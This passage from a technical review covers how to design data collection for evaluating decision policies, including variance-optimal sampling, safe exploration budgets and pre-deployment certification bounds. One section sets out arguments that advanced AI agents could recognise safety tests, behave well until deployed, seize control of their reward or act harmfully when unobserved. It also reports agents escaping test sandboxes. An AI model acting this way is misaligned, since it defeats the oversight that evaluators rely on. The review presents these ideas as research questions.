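Evaluators often want to know whether a new policy is better than the current one. The best trials for this comparison may be quite different from the best trials for estimating the new policy's value. For example, the earlier rival policy picks C exactly as often as the target policy does, so trying C would not improve the comparison, although it is the best way to estimate either policy's value. The comparison improves most if all 1,000 new trials go to B, which lowers the standard error of the difference from 0.0033 to 0.0025.

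Gupta and Maji (2026), in *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing*, derive the general rule for new data. They subtract a predicted reward $m(x,a)$ from each outcome, as in the doubly robust estimator, and sample each action in proportion to

$$\big|\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)\big|\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(r-m(x,a))^2\mid x,a\big]}.$$

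The first factor is how much the policies disagree, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after the prediction. An ordinary A/B test assigns each user to one of the two policies and compares average outcomes. If both policies usually show the same popular item, most of the test's data only add noise to the comparison.

Gupta and Maji tested their design in simulations with 25, 50 or 75 actions and a true difference of about 0.005 between the policies. The better version of their design needed 39% to 51% as much traffic as an evenly split test to reach the same mean squared error, even when the analysis of that test accounted for the overlap between the policies. With 10,000 interactions, it ranked the wrong policy higher in 5% to 13% of runs, compared with 23% to 32% for an ordinary A/B test. Even so, the difference was statistically significant in fewer than 40% of the runs.

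The savings do not count the 10,000 or 30,000 earlier records used to choose the design. Those records came from uniformly random actions, and few organisations have that many records of this kind. If rewards do not change between the two stages, as assumed in the study, the earlier records could also have helped estimate the difference.

### Trials that rely on a model

When there are many actions, a model of the rewards lets a trial of one action provide information about others. Mukherjee, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *SPEED*, assume that the average reward is a weighted sum of the action's features $\phi(a)$. If $\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector under the target policy, the variance of its estimated value is

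$$\frac1n\,\phi_\pi^\top\Big(\sum_a\mu(a)\,\frac{\phi(a)\phi(a)^\top}{\sigma^2(a)}\Big)^{-1}\phi_\pi.$$

The design that minimises this expression differs from the standard ones in statistics. A-optimality minimises the total variance of the model's weights, while G-optimality minimises the error for the action that the model predicts least well. Neither takes the target policy into account. When each action has its own separate feature, the expression reduces to the sum for a single decision. (For that case the paper gives the best proportions as $\pi^2\sigma^2$, but minimising its own formula gives $\pi\sigma$.)

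These designs can leave out actions that the target policy uses. In the example, suppose A, B and C are doses of 1, 2 and 3 units and the average reward is a straight line in the dose. If all doses are equally noisy, every design with an average dose of 2.3, the target policy's average, gives the smallest possible error. One such design gives dose 1 in 35% of trials and dose 3 in 65%, and never gives dose 2. Giving dose 2 in a few trials while keeping the average dose at 2.3 would not reduce precision, and it would test whether the relationship is a straight line.

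### You cannot sample a state without reaching it

An experimenter facing a single decision can try any action at any time, but in a sequence of decisions, they can try an action only after the process reaches a state where it applies. If 2% of patients develop a complication regardless of their first treatment, 1,000 patients provide about 20 opportunities to try a drug for it, and no experimental design can increase that number.

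Trying the drug 1,000 times would take 50,000 patients. But having only 20 trials matters less for evaluating a policy than for studying the drug, because the target policy also encounters the complication in only 2% of patients. With an outcome variance of 0.25, those 20 trials contribute 0.0022 to the standard error of the policy's value.

Let $\omega(s,a)$ be the share of all steps that the experiment spends on action $a$ in state $s$. If the process runs continuously, these shares must satisfy a balance equation for every state:

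$$\sum_a\omega(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\omega(s',a').$$

The left side is how often the process leaves $s$, and the right side is how often it arrives. For experiments that restart, a similar equation holds at each step. The shares that satisfy all these equations form a *polytope*, a region with flat sides. Each point in it corresponds to a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\omega(s,a)/\sum_b\omega(s,b)$.

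The best design is then the point in the polytope that minimises

$$\sum_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)^2\,v(s,a)}{\omega(s,a)},$$

where $v(s,a)$ is the variance of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Without the balance equations, the solution would be proportional to $d^\pi\sqrt v$, which may demand more visits to a remote state than any policy can make. With them, the design also includes actions that the target policy never takes, if they lead quickly to states that need more data. An earlier treatment that makes the complication more common could therefore look attractive to a designer who considers only precision.

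Russo and Pacchiano (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation*, use the same constraint to evaluate several deterministic policies under several reward functions from one set of data. They want every value, from every starting state, to be within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$. The rewards are known and the transitions are not. For each policy and reward function, let $\rho(s)$ be the largest amount by which the value of a possible next state can differ from the average after the policy's action in $s$. Their design minimises the largest value of

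$$\frac{\gamma^2\rho(s)^2}{4\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2\,\omega(s,\pi(s))}$$

over all policies, reward functions and states. If every next state is equally valuable, $\rho(s)$ is zero and there is no need to learn where the action leads. The requirement depends on the hardest combination of policy and reward function, not on the sum over all combinations, since a single visit can help evaluate many of them.

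Russo and Pacchiano prove that, as $\delta$ approaches zero, their algorithm needs at most four times the minimum of this expression, multiplied by $\ln(1/\delta)$. If $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.5$, $\delta=0.05$, and the hardest state has $\rho=1$ and receives 1% of the visits, the formula gives about 97,000 steps. The algorithm's stopping rule adds a term that grows with the number of states and actions. Russo and Pacchiano also prove a lower bound for any method, but the gap between that bound and their simpler expression is unknown.

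The algorithm estimated values accurately in all four small test environments, with three target policies in each, while competing methods did well in some and poorly in others. GVFExplorer, a competitor that chooses its policy without the balance equations, did worse where uniformly random actions rarely reach the rewards, because the route to a state matters most there.

When there are too many states to list, *behaviour-policy search* adjusts the data-collecting policy directly. Hanna and colleagues introduced the method in 2017, and Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, build on it. It starts with a policy $\pi_\theta$ whose parameters $\theta$ can vary and follows the gradient of the estimator's variance. For importance weighting of whole runs, with $g$ the total reward of a run and $w$ its weight, that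 gradient is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[(wg)^2\sum_t\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Each step toward lower variance raises the probability of a run's actions in proportion to the square of the run's importance-weighted reward. If the "reward" is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, only runs with crashes affect the gradient, so the search moves toward policies that crash more often. The importance weights correct the estimate for the extra crashes. Researchers can estimate the gradient from sample runs without a formula for the environment, and they usually do the search in a simulator.

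### Deciding when to stop

Sometimes we only need to know whether a policy's value exceeds a threshold, such as the value of the current policy. Ariu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how many samples this takes in *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes*. The number depends on the environment that is hardest to distinguish from the true one, among those where the policy's value is on the other side of the threshold.

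For a single decision with normally distributed rewards and known variances, the resulting number of trials is approximately

$$n\approx\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\Delta^2}\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2\sigma^2(a)}{\mu(a)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the value and the threshold. The sum is the one that the best design for estimation minimises, so the same trials are best for both tasks. With $\delta=0.05$ and a sum of 0.25, a distance of 0.05 requires about 600 trials and a distance of 0.1 about 150. A test that can stop early saves most when the policy is far better or far worse than the threshold.

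Sequences are harder, because the value can be above the threshold in two environments but below it in their average. The set of alternatives is then not convex, so a direct search may miss the closest one. Ariu and colleagues instead look for the most extreme value among all environments still compatible with the data. Their algorithm needs the smallest possible number of samples as $\delta$ approaches zero. In experiments with up to five states and five actions, a simplified version needed fewer samples than an adapted earlier method at every error probability tested.

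These results assume that the experimenter can sample any action in any state directly and fixes the proportions in advance. That is realistic for a simulator that can start in any state, but not for patients or cars. The method also determines only when to stop sampling, not which actions to sample.

### Designing with unknown variances and dynamics

The best design depends on how noisy each action is and where it leads, which nobody knows before the trials. The designer has to guess, but moderately wrong guesses do little harm. Suppose a target policy chooses equally between two equally noisy actions, but the designer believes that one has twice the standard deviation of the other. The designer then gives the supposedly noisier action two thirds of the trials, and the variance of the estimate is only 12.5% above the minimum.

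A guess of zero is far more dangerous. If C fails 1% of the time, a pilot of 100 trials has a 37% chance of containing no failures, which would make the estimated variance zero. A design based on that estimate would never try C again. Gupta and Maji guard against such mistakes by choosing 5% of actions uniformly at random. Every action keeps at least 95% of its planned probability, so the part of the variance that the design controls rises by at most 5.3%.

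Mukherjee and colleagues use a pilot of $\sqrt n$ trials, such as 100 out of 10,000, to estimate the variances, and then compute the best design for the rest. The resulting error exceeds that of a designer who knows the variances from the start, but the excess shrinks in proportion to $n^{-3/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a hundred times as many trials make it a thousand times smaller. Running the target policy instead leaves an excess that shrinks only as fast as the error itself, so it remains a roughly constant fraction of the error.

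This guarantee requires enough trials, and the number needed grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest variances. For actions that fail 50% and 1% of the time, the squared ratio is about 640, so the guarantee is of little use for rare failures. In experiments based on film ratings, wine quality and air quality, the method had lower errors than the alternatives as the number of trials grew. On the film data, its errors were slightly higher at first because of the pilot. The rewards in the film test came from a fitted linear model, so the test did not cover cases where the linear assumption fails.

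Using early results to choose later trials can also bias an ordinary average. If an action does badly by chance and the experimenter stops trying it, its average stays too low. An action that does well by chance gets more trials, which tend to bring its average back toward the true value. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this bias by leaving the pilot data out of the final estimate. Gupta and Maji fix the design and the reward predictions before collecting the comparison data.

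Unknown dynamics are a bigger obstacle, because a designer cannot plan a route through states that nobody has seen. Russo and Pacchiano recompute the best design as the data come in, using the current estimate of the transitions. In a state visited $N$ times, they also choose an action from a separate exploration policy, for example uniformly at random, with probability $1/N$, so that a wrong early estimate cannot rule out an action forever. Their proof assumes that the process can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible events such as a patient's death, unless the experiment can start again.

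Another way to plan is to use a simulator, but it may not match the real environment. Chen and colleagues therefore choose the data-collecting policy that does best under the worst dynamics in a set the user specifies. Their algorithm alternates between changing the simulated dynamics to maximize the variance and changing the policy to reduce it.

Tests on randomly generated environments and an inventory problem exposed each method to the dynamics that hurt it most. Variance increased more for two earlier methods of choosing a data-collecting policy than for running the target policy, and it increased least for the robust method. These are increases, so the earlier methods did not necessarily have the highest variance overall. In a separate test with the same altered dynamics for all methods, the robust method had a lower variance than running the target policy.

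For a restricted class of policies, Chen and colleagues bound the gap to the best worst-case variance by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of updates, and the second is the average error in finding the worst dynamics. The second is hard to control because they prove only that the search over dynamics converges to a point where the gradient is zero, which need not be the true worst case. The first contains the factor $C^{2H}$, where $C$ is the largest ratio of action probabilities at a single step and $H$ is the number of steps. For $C = 2$ and $H = 10$, this factor is about a million.

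## Can the missing data be collected safely?

In the three-action example, C is the most useful action to try because the log has no record of it. For the same reason, nobody can tell from the log whether C is safe to try. Only trials of C can provide the missing records, and if C always fails, 1,000 trials will produce 1,000 failures.

### A budget for losses

A common compromise is to limit how much reward the data collection may lose. The current policy in the example has an average reward of 0.5. Suppose its owner accepts a loss of at most 5%, so the average must stay at or above 0.475. The owner also assumes that C earns no reward until someone has tried it. Sending a share $p$ of the traffic to C could then lower the average to $0.5(1-p)$, so $p$ can be at most 5%. At that rate, a thousand trials of C take 20,000 interactions.

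This cap slows the experiment, but if C is worthless, 1,000 trials of it still lose 500 units of reward. Going slowly lets the owner stop early, after losing 50 units in the first 100 trials. The cap also makes the estimate of the target policy's value less precise. With 1,000 new interactions, it allows only 50 trials of C, so the estimate's standard error is about 0.036, compared with 0.0093 if all 1,000 went to C.

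Good early results can raise the cap. Suppose the first 100 trials of C have an average reward of 0.5, with a 95% interval that starts at about 0.40. Another trial then loses at most 0.1 on average instead of 0.5, so C can have 25% of the traffic. The other 900 trials take 3,600 interactions, for a total of 5,600 instead of 20,000. If the first 100 trials average 0.2 instead, the cap rises only to about 6.6%. In both cases the owner relies on an interval that can be wrong, which leaves a small chance of losing more than 5%.

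### Why random exploration wastes the budget

Many companies explore by following the current policy in 95% of cases and choosing uniformly among all actions in the other 5%. In *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, Zhu and Kveton (2021) show that this is safe but generally collects less information than it could.

They require the logging policy to earn at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the current policy's reward, whatever the average rewards are. Every action must therefore keep at least $\alpha$ times its current probability. If some action got less, the requirement would fail in an environment where only that action earns anything. Within this limit, they maximise the probability of the least-used action.

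In their example, the current policy has probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and $\alpha=0.8$. The minimum probabilities are therefore 0.08, 0.24 and 0.48, which leaves 20% of the traffic free. *Water-filling* adds this free traffic to the rarest action until its probability equals that of the next rarest, and then raises both together. The result is 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48. The best safe mixture of the current policy and uniform choice gives the rarest action only 0.205, because part of the free traffic goes to actions that are already common.

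The difference is larger in the three-action example, where the current policy almost always chooses A:

| Design, with a permitted loss of 5% | Share of C | Interactions for 1,000 trials of C |
|---|---|---|
| 95% current policy, 5% uniform | 1.7% | 60,000 |
| Best safe mixture with uniform choice | 2.6% | 38,000 |
| Water-filling | 5% | 20,000 |

Zhu and Kveton also use existing knowledge by setting a lower and an upper limit on each action's average reward. They then solve a linear programme to find the best logging policy that is safe for all rewards within those limits. Knowing that A and B both average 0.5 does not raise the cap on C's traffic, because C could still be worthless. But if the log shows that B averages 0.6, moving traffic from A to B earns extra reward, which allows the owner to send more traffic to C. The current policy's average is then 0.51, and C can have up to 19%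 of the traffic if B gets the rest.

### Spending the budget on one question

Water-filling treats every action as equally worth studying. Wan, Kveton and Song (2022), in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, design the data collection for a particular comparison between a target policy $\pi_1$ and a safe baseline $\pi_0$. Their method, SEPEC, minimises

$$\sum_a\frac{\big(\pi_1(a)-\pi_0(a)\big)^2}{\pi_e(a)}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \pi_e(a)\ge(1-\epsilon)\,\pi_0(a)\ \text{for every }a,$$

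where $\pi_e$ is the logging policy and $\epsilon$ the permitted loss. The sum replaces the unknown means and variances of the rewards with common upper bounds. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it.

In their example, the baseline chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the target policy chooses among them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Both choose the third action equally often, so trying it does not help compare them. Without a safety limit, the best design splits all its trials between the first two actions. With a permitted loss of 50%, the third action must keep 25% of the traffic, and the first two get 37.5% each. By SEPEC's measure of error, water-filling needs 12.5% more data than this design for the same accuracy, and splitting traffic evenly between the two policies needs 50% more.

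An existing log can also help SEPEC by narrowing the range of plausible rewards, which loosens the safety limit. The log does not otherwise change the design, because Wan and colleagues weight each record by its own logging policy.

### Safety limits for sequences

When decisions come in sequence, an exploratory action can be harmless in itself but lead to harmful states. *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2024) gives each step a safety cost as well as a reward. Its method, SCOPE, works backward from the last step to find the logging policy that gives the lowest-variance estimate while keeping the expected future cost from every state to at most $1+\epsilon$ times the target policy's. The target policy always meets this limit, so a solution always exists, and the estimate's variance is never higher than it would be from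 running the target policy.

In grid-world tests with $\epsilon=0$, SCOPE's cost per run was about 0.85 times the target policy's, compared with about 1.6 times for an earlier method that minimised variance alone. On five simulated robots, SCOPE matched the accuracy of 1,000 runs of the target policy at 25% to 58% less total cost.

These savings are useful when the target policy is already acceptable to run. A promise to do no worse than the target policy is little protection if nobody knows whether that policy is safe. The method also learns the costs from an existing log, so it has to extrapolate to estimate the cost of an action the log doesn't contain. Chen and colleagues recommend running the target policy when the log is too small, but an organisation with an untested policy wants to avoid doing that.

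Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024), in *SaVeR*, measure safety against a default policy that is already in use. Each run has a safety score, where higher is better. After every run, the total expected score so far must be at least $1-\alpha$ times what the default policy would have earned, where $\alpha$ is now the permitted loss. The algorithm keeps an account of its surplus, using cautious estimates of the scores:

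- If the account is negative, it runs the default policy.
- If the account is not negative and the experiment is still in its first $\sqrt K$ of $K$ runs, it explores to learn the safety scores.
- Otherwise, it runs its current estimate of the most informative design, which favours actions that are noisy or lead to noisy states.

In the three-action example with a permitted loss of 5%, each use of the current policy yields 0.025 more than the required minimum, and a trial of C, if worthless, falls 0.475 short of it. It therefore takes 19 ordinary interactions to offset one trial of C, which again limits C to 5% of interactions.

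Sometimes no safe method can come close to the best unrestricted design. Mukherjee and colleagues prove this with an example of three actions. The default has a safety score of 0.5, the second action $0.5+\alpha$, and the third 0. The third action is unsafe, and its reward has a variance of 0.25, against 0.001 for the others. If the target policy chooses evenly among the three, the best unrestricted design spends 89% of its trials on the third action. With a permitted loss of 5%, a safe design can spend at most 14% of its trials there, and the variance of its estimate is about six times as large. More data reduces both variances but doesn't change their ratio.

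To exclude such cases, the theory assumes a *tractability condition*:

$$\sqrt n\ \ge\ \frac{x}{C_\sigma x-1},\qquad x=\frac1\alpha\Big(1-\frac{V^-}{V_0}\Big).$$

Here $n$ is the total number of steps, $V_0$ and $V^-$ are the safety scores of the default policy and the worst possible policy, and $C_\sigma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the reward variances. The denominator must be positive. According to the paper, a stricter safety limit requires more data, but the printed formula gives the opposite result. With $C_\sigma=0.5$ and $V^-=0$, it requires 16 steps for a permitted loss of 25% and only 5 for a permitted loss of 5%. The condition is therefore a poor guide to whether a real problem is tractable.

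Under this assumption, SaVeR's error exceeds a bound on the error of a safe designer who knows the variances. The excess shrinks in proportion to $n^{-3/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof covers only tree-shaped problems, where a single path leads to each state, and it assumes that the transition probabilities are known.

The experiments covered two single-decision problems (one based on film ratings), a tree with 15 states and a grid with 16 cells. SaVeR had a lower error than a method that ran the target policy whenever the safety constraint allowed it. On the single-decision problems, it also had a lower error than SEPEC, which used the safe action more than necessary. The grid is not a tree, so the theory does not guarantee SaVeR's advantage there. All four problems are far smaller than those in a hospital or a road network.

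### When one trial may be too many

All these methods limit an average, so good results can offset bad ones. That makes sense for clicks or sales but not for deaths, because 19 patients who do well under the usual treatment do not make up for one killed by an experiment.

When harm is irreversible, the chance that it ever happens is what matters. A policy with a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe per decision has a low average risk, but over 10,000 decisions a catastrophe is almost certain. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) distinguishes guarantees that the average chance of catastrophe goes to zero from its own guarantee that the total chance goes to zero.

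Running trials of C cannot by itself establish that those trials are safe enough. To keep the total risk of a catastrophe below 1% over 1,000 trials, the risk per trial must be no more than about one in 100,000. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 trials without a catastrophe.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest form of the problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the learner starts with no information about which is which. Trying either action once would reveal the difference, but a learner that tries the wrong one is then stuck with low reward.

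*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that can abstain when an action might do unlimited harm. Abstaining avoids the harm but adds no record of the action. Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask a mentor to show what they would do, as a surgical robot might ask a supervising surgeon. The agent asks when a situation is unlike any it has seen, and assumes that what it learned in one situation carries over to similar ones. They prove that the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero over time.

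The guarantee improves very slowly when situations have many features. With one feature, the bound on the average shortfall shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ steps. With eight features, it shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/18}$, so making it ten times smaller takes $10^{18}$ times as many steps. Asking for help also may not provide the data that evaluation needs. If the mentor always avoids C, the agent learns to avoid it too, and the value of a target policy that uses C remains unknown.

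### Extending coverage in stages

Organisations usually move to a very different policy in steps. They can deploy a modest change, collect data on it and use those data to judge the next change. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) presents an algorithm, SEA, that automates this for search engines and similar systems. SEA learns a new policy from the log while the old one keeps running. It deploys the new policy only when a lower confidence bound on its value is at least as high as an upper bound on the value of the policy in use. The new policy then produces data on actions that the old one rarely took.

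Because this rule allows no loss, SEA can try unknown actions only when improvements elsewhere make up for the possible loss. In the three-action example, A and B both average 0.5, so any policy that includes C might be worse than the current one, and SEA would never deploy it. If B averages 0.6 instead, a policy that chooses B 85% of the time and C 15% of the time earns at least 0.51, which is what the current policy earns. With enough data, SEA could approve a policy that chooses C slightly less often than that.

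SEA's safety theorem also applies to each moment separately. With the setting that Jagerman and colleagues use, the chance of deploying a worse policy is at most 10% at any given time. But the algorithm checks again after every interaction, and the theorem does not limit the chance of at least one mistake over the whole run.

Staged deployment can also get stuck on policies close to the one it started with. Importance weighting gives precise estimates for policies similar to the one that produced the data, so those policies are the most likely to pass the next safety test. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, therefore deploy several different policies that have all passed, and collect an equal share of the data with each. In a small grid world, they found policies of similar quality that chose different actions in 9 of the 16 cells.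 Their test relies on the normal approximation, so it does not strictly guarantee safety.

Engineers can also give the new policy to a small share of users first, which limits the number of people affected. A small rollout will probably miss rare failures, and it cannot show effects that appear only when everyone has the policy. For example, a few self-driving cars among human drivers provide little evidence about a road where every car uses the same software.

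*Shadow running* avoids the risk by feeding live situations to the new policy and recording its choices without carrying them out. In the example, this would confirm that the policy picks C half the time, but it would not measure the reward for C. When decisions come in sequence, the shadow policy also sees only the situations that the old policy creates. For example, a driving policy run this way is never tested on recovering from its own steering.

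Some trials are reversible. A doctor can start with a low dose and stop at the first bad sign, and a safety driver can take over from a self-driving car. But stopping early leaves the data without the later part of the run, where the worst consequences might appear, and the effects of high doses still have to be extrapolated from low ones.

A simulator can try C many times without hurting anyone, and it can start in states that are hard to reach in the real system. Its results for C still depend on the assumptions built into it. Engineers can combine it with staged deployment by checking its predictions against the real data from each stage before relying on it for the next. Even if the predictions have matched the data so far, the system's behavior could change suddenly just beyond the tested region.

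### Testing an agent that may recognise the test

These methods assume that the policy behaves the same way in the same recorded situation, whether or not someone is testing it. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, *Science*, 2024) questions this assumption for advanced AI. It discusses *long-term planning agents*, which prefer plans they expect to better serve a given goal over a long period, and argues that safety tests of sufficiently capable ones are either dangerous or uninformative.

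Testers who want to know whether an agent would escape human control if it could might give it a real opportunity, but it may succeed. They could give it a fake one instead, but if the agent recognises the test, it has a reason to behave well until it is deployed. Cohen said in an interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, that tricking agents might work for years and then fail as soon as one of them recognises the trick.

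The uninformative case closely resembles the proof about two environments with the same log. If two agents recognise every test, one that would never seize control and one that would do so whenever it expected to succeed can produce identical test records, however many tests there are. In ordinary off-policy evaluation the analyst knows the policy and lacks only its results, but here the agent's policy is itself unknown.

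Lack of coverage shows only that the tests can't distinguish the two agents. It gives no reason to expect the dangerous one. The full argument needs further premises:

- *Capability.* The agent could escape or do serious damage if the opportunity were real. Otherwise, a realistic test would be safe.
- *Recognition.* The agent can tell a fake opportunity from a real one.
- *Motive.* The agent's goal gives it a reason to take control, and it cares enough about what happens after the test to hide this.
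- *No other evidence.* Testers have no adequate way to judge the agent from its internal workings or from a theory of how its training shapes its goals.

The premise about motive is the most open to dispute. Cohen defends it with an earlier argument about agents trained to maximise reward. It holds that a sufficiently capable agent would consider that it could secure high reward by taking over the process that delivers it, and would then have a motive to stop anyone from interfering. He acknowledges that some long-term planning agents could be harmless, but says nobody knows how to build them reliably.

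An agent may not recognise every test. If it has a 1% chance of missing each test, independently of the others, and misbehaves whenever it misses one, 300 tests have a 95% chance of exposing it. In practice, one clue may let it recognise every test. An agent that knows it can be fooled may also behave well whenever it is unsure whether it is being tested. The tests would then reveal nothing about its goals, but it would also behave well after deployment whenever it was unsure.

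Some evidence supports parts of the argument. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which leading language models could often distinguish tests from real use. According to the security company Red Sky Alliance, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI escaped their test environments during cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, and some hacked into real systems. These incidents show that a test can itself cause harm, but not that the agents were hiding a long-term plan, which the argument also requires.

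Later papers raise the same concern but propose different responses. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) agrees that tests are likely to become uninformative if they ignore how an agent might reason about them, and proposes using game theory to design and check them. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that an agent could behave harmlessly until a set date after its release, or act harmfully only when its supervisors are not watching. The paper proposes regulating agents according to how autonomously they operate.

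Cohen favours a ban on building long-term planning agents that are capable enough to escape control, until someone can verify that they are safe. He has also proposed a design in which the agent works with a person in a sealed room and is designed to maximise only the reward it receives before the door opens. It would gain nothing from passing a test in order to act later, but Cohen concedes that an agent cut off from the outside world would be inconvenient for some uses.

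## What can a certificate issued before deployment promise?

Once the data are collected, an organisation can use a confidence bound to set a rule for deciding whether to deploy the new policy. If the aim is good performance, it deploys the policy when the lower bound on the policy's value reaches a threshold, such as the value of the current policy. If the aim is to limit harm, it deploys the policy when the upper bound on the failure rate is no higher than a fixed limit. Otherwise, the result is *inconclusive*.

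Suppose the current policy is worth 0.50 and the estimate for a new one is 0.56. The new policy passes if its lower bound is 0.52, but not if the bound is 0.47. A policy can fail without being worse than the current one, because the log may contain too few of the actions it would take.

### Bounds for a policy that nobody has run

Early methods for evaluating sequential policies from logs gave estimates without confidence bounds. In *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) showed how to compute a lower confidence bound on a policy's expected total reward without running the policy. They multiply each recorded run's reward by its importance weight, then apply an inequality suited to values that are mostly near zero but occasionally very large.

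If rewards are never negative, a team can cap such extreme values and still get a valid lower bound. Capping can only reduce the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. With an upper bound on harm, capping could hide failures. The team can avoid this by using a lower bound on the success rate instead. That bound also stays valid when the log lacks some of the policy's actions, but it can require far more data when failures are rare.

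Strict bounds of this kind often need more runs than are available. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, report that bootstrapping can cut the number needed by about a factor of ten. The analyst builds many new logs by sampling runs from the original with replacement, computes an estimate from each, and uses a low percentile of the estimates as the bound. Hanna and colleagues call the result "semi-safe" because its error rate only approximates the chosen one. Resampling can't add an action that the original log lacks. If a fitted model fills that gap with a wrong assumption, every resampled estimate can contain the same error.

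### Choosing among many candidates

If a team picks the policy that scores best among many on one log, it tends to pick one that looks better on that log than it is, by chance. A bound that is valid for each policy separately is therefore not enough. In simulations from *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026), a rule that did not correct for this selection issued false certificates about 10% of the time, though its nominal error rate was 5%.

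The simplest correction divides the permitted error among the candidates. With 100 candidates and a total error of 5%, each bound may fail with probability 0.05%. All the bounds then hold simultaneously with probability at least 95%, so the team can choose any policy that passes. The number of records needed grows slowly with the number of candidates $K$, because the usual bounds depend on $K$ through $\ln(2K/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the total permitted error. Going from one candidate to 2,949 roughly triples the records needed.

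Another option is to choose the policy on one part of the log and certify it on the rest. This needs no correction for the search, but each step has less data. In the simulations by Bourigault and Bourigault, splitting needed 1.4 to 1.9 times as many records as a corrected method that used the whole log.

Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) offer a third option in *SNPL*, which they tested on 2,949 candidate rules for deciding which users of a consumer technology company should receive text messages. A rule had to improve user retention without raising messaging costs by more than 50%, and the permitted error was 10%. Their algorithm adds random noise to each candidate's lower bound and to the passing threshold, and stops once it has a small set of promising rules. Because of the noise, changing any single record hardly affects which rules enter the set. The final bounds then need a correction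 for the small set and a modest allowance for the selection, instead of a correction for all 2,949 candidates. If no rule passes, the algorithm returns the existing policy. It found an acceptable improvement up to four times as often as the alternatives did.

Repeating the whole procedure also adds risk. In their policy-improvement paper, Thomas and colleagues proposed running their algorithm repeatedly as new data arrived, and stated that the chance of ever accepting a policy below the floor was at most $2\delta$. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the bound to $k\delta$ for $k$ rounds. With $\delta=5\%$ and ten rounds, the bound is 50% instead of 10%. The true risk may be lower, but nobody has shown that it is.

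### When failures are rare

Suppose testers run a policy $n$ times and see no failure. If the true failure rate is $q$, this happens with probability $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad q\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac3n.$$

Three hundred runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. Stricter limits quickly become impractical to verify by testing alone. Levy and Perl (2026) note in *Bounding the Black Box* that aviation standards allow critical functions such as flight control to fail at most once in a billion operating hours. Showing this through testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

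Levy and Perl propose that AI regulators set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs, and that a statistical test then compute an upper bound on the failure rate. Their test disturbs inputs at random and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then fits a normal distribution to those scores, transforming them first if necessary. The estimate for very rare failures therefore depends on the tail of the fitted curve, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the curve does not always fit the scores. The certificate covers only random disturbances within the chosen range, not deliberate attacks.

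A good policy can also fail a test by bad luck. If the allowed failure rate is 1% and the policy fails 0.5% of the time, it has a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. To give it a 90% chance of passing, testers need about 2,550 runs and can accept up to 17 failures.

### The cost of poor coverage

Logged data make this task harder, because only some of the records show what happens after the new policy's choices. Bourigault and Bourigault calculate how much harder for single decisions. In their main example, an operator wants to certify that at least 99% of requests will cost no more than a set amount. A "failure" is a request that costs more, so the failure budget is $u=1\%$.

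Let $W$ be an upper limit on every importance weight. If the log comes from the target policy itself, $W$ is 1. If the policy always takes an action that the logging policy takes one time in 20, $W$ is 20. The certificate uses $\hat G$, the inverse propensity estimate of the failure rate. With $\hat\sigma^2$ as the sample variance of the weighted outcomes, the upper bound is

$$U=\hat G+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ell}{n}}+\frac{7W\ell}{3(n-1)},\qquad \ell=\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}.$$

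The operator may deploy any candidate with $U\le u$. For one candidate and $\delta=5\%$, a log with no relevant failures gives a bound of about $8.6\,W/n$. Even at $W=1$, this bound is nearly three times the $3/n$ from an exact calculation.

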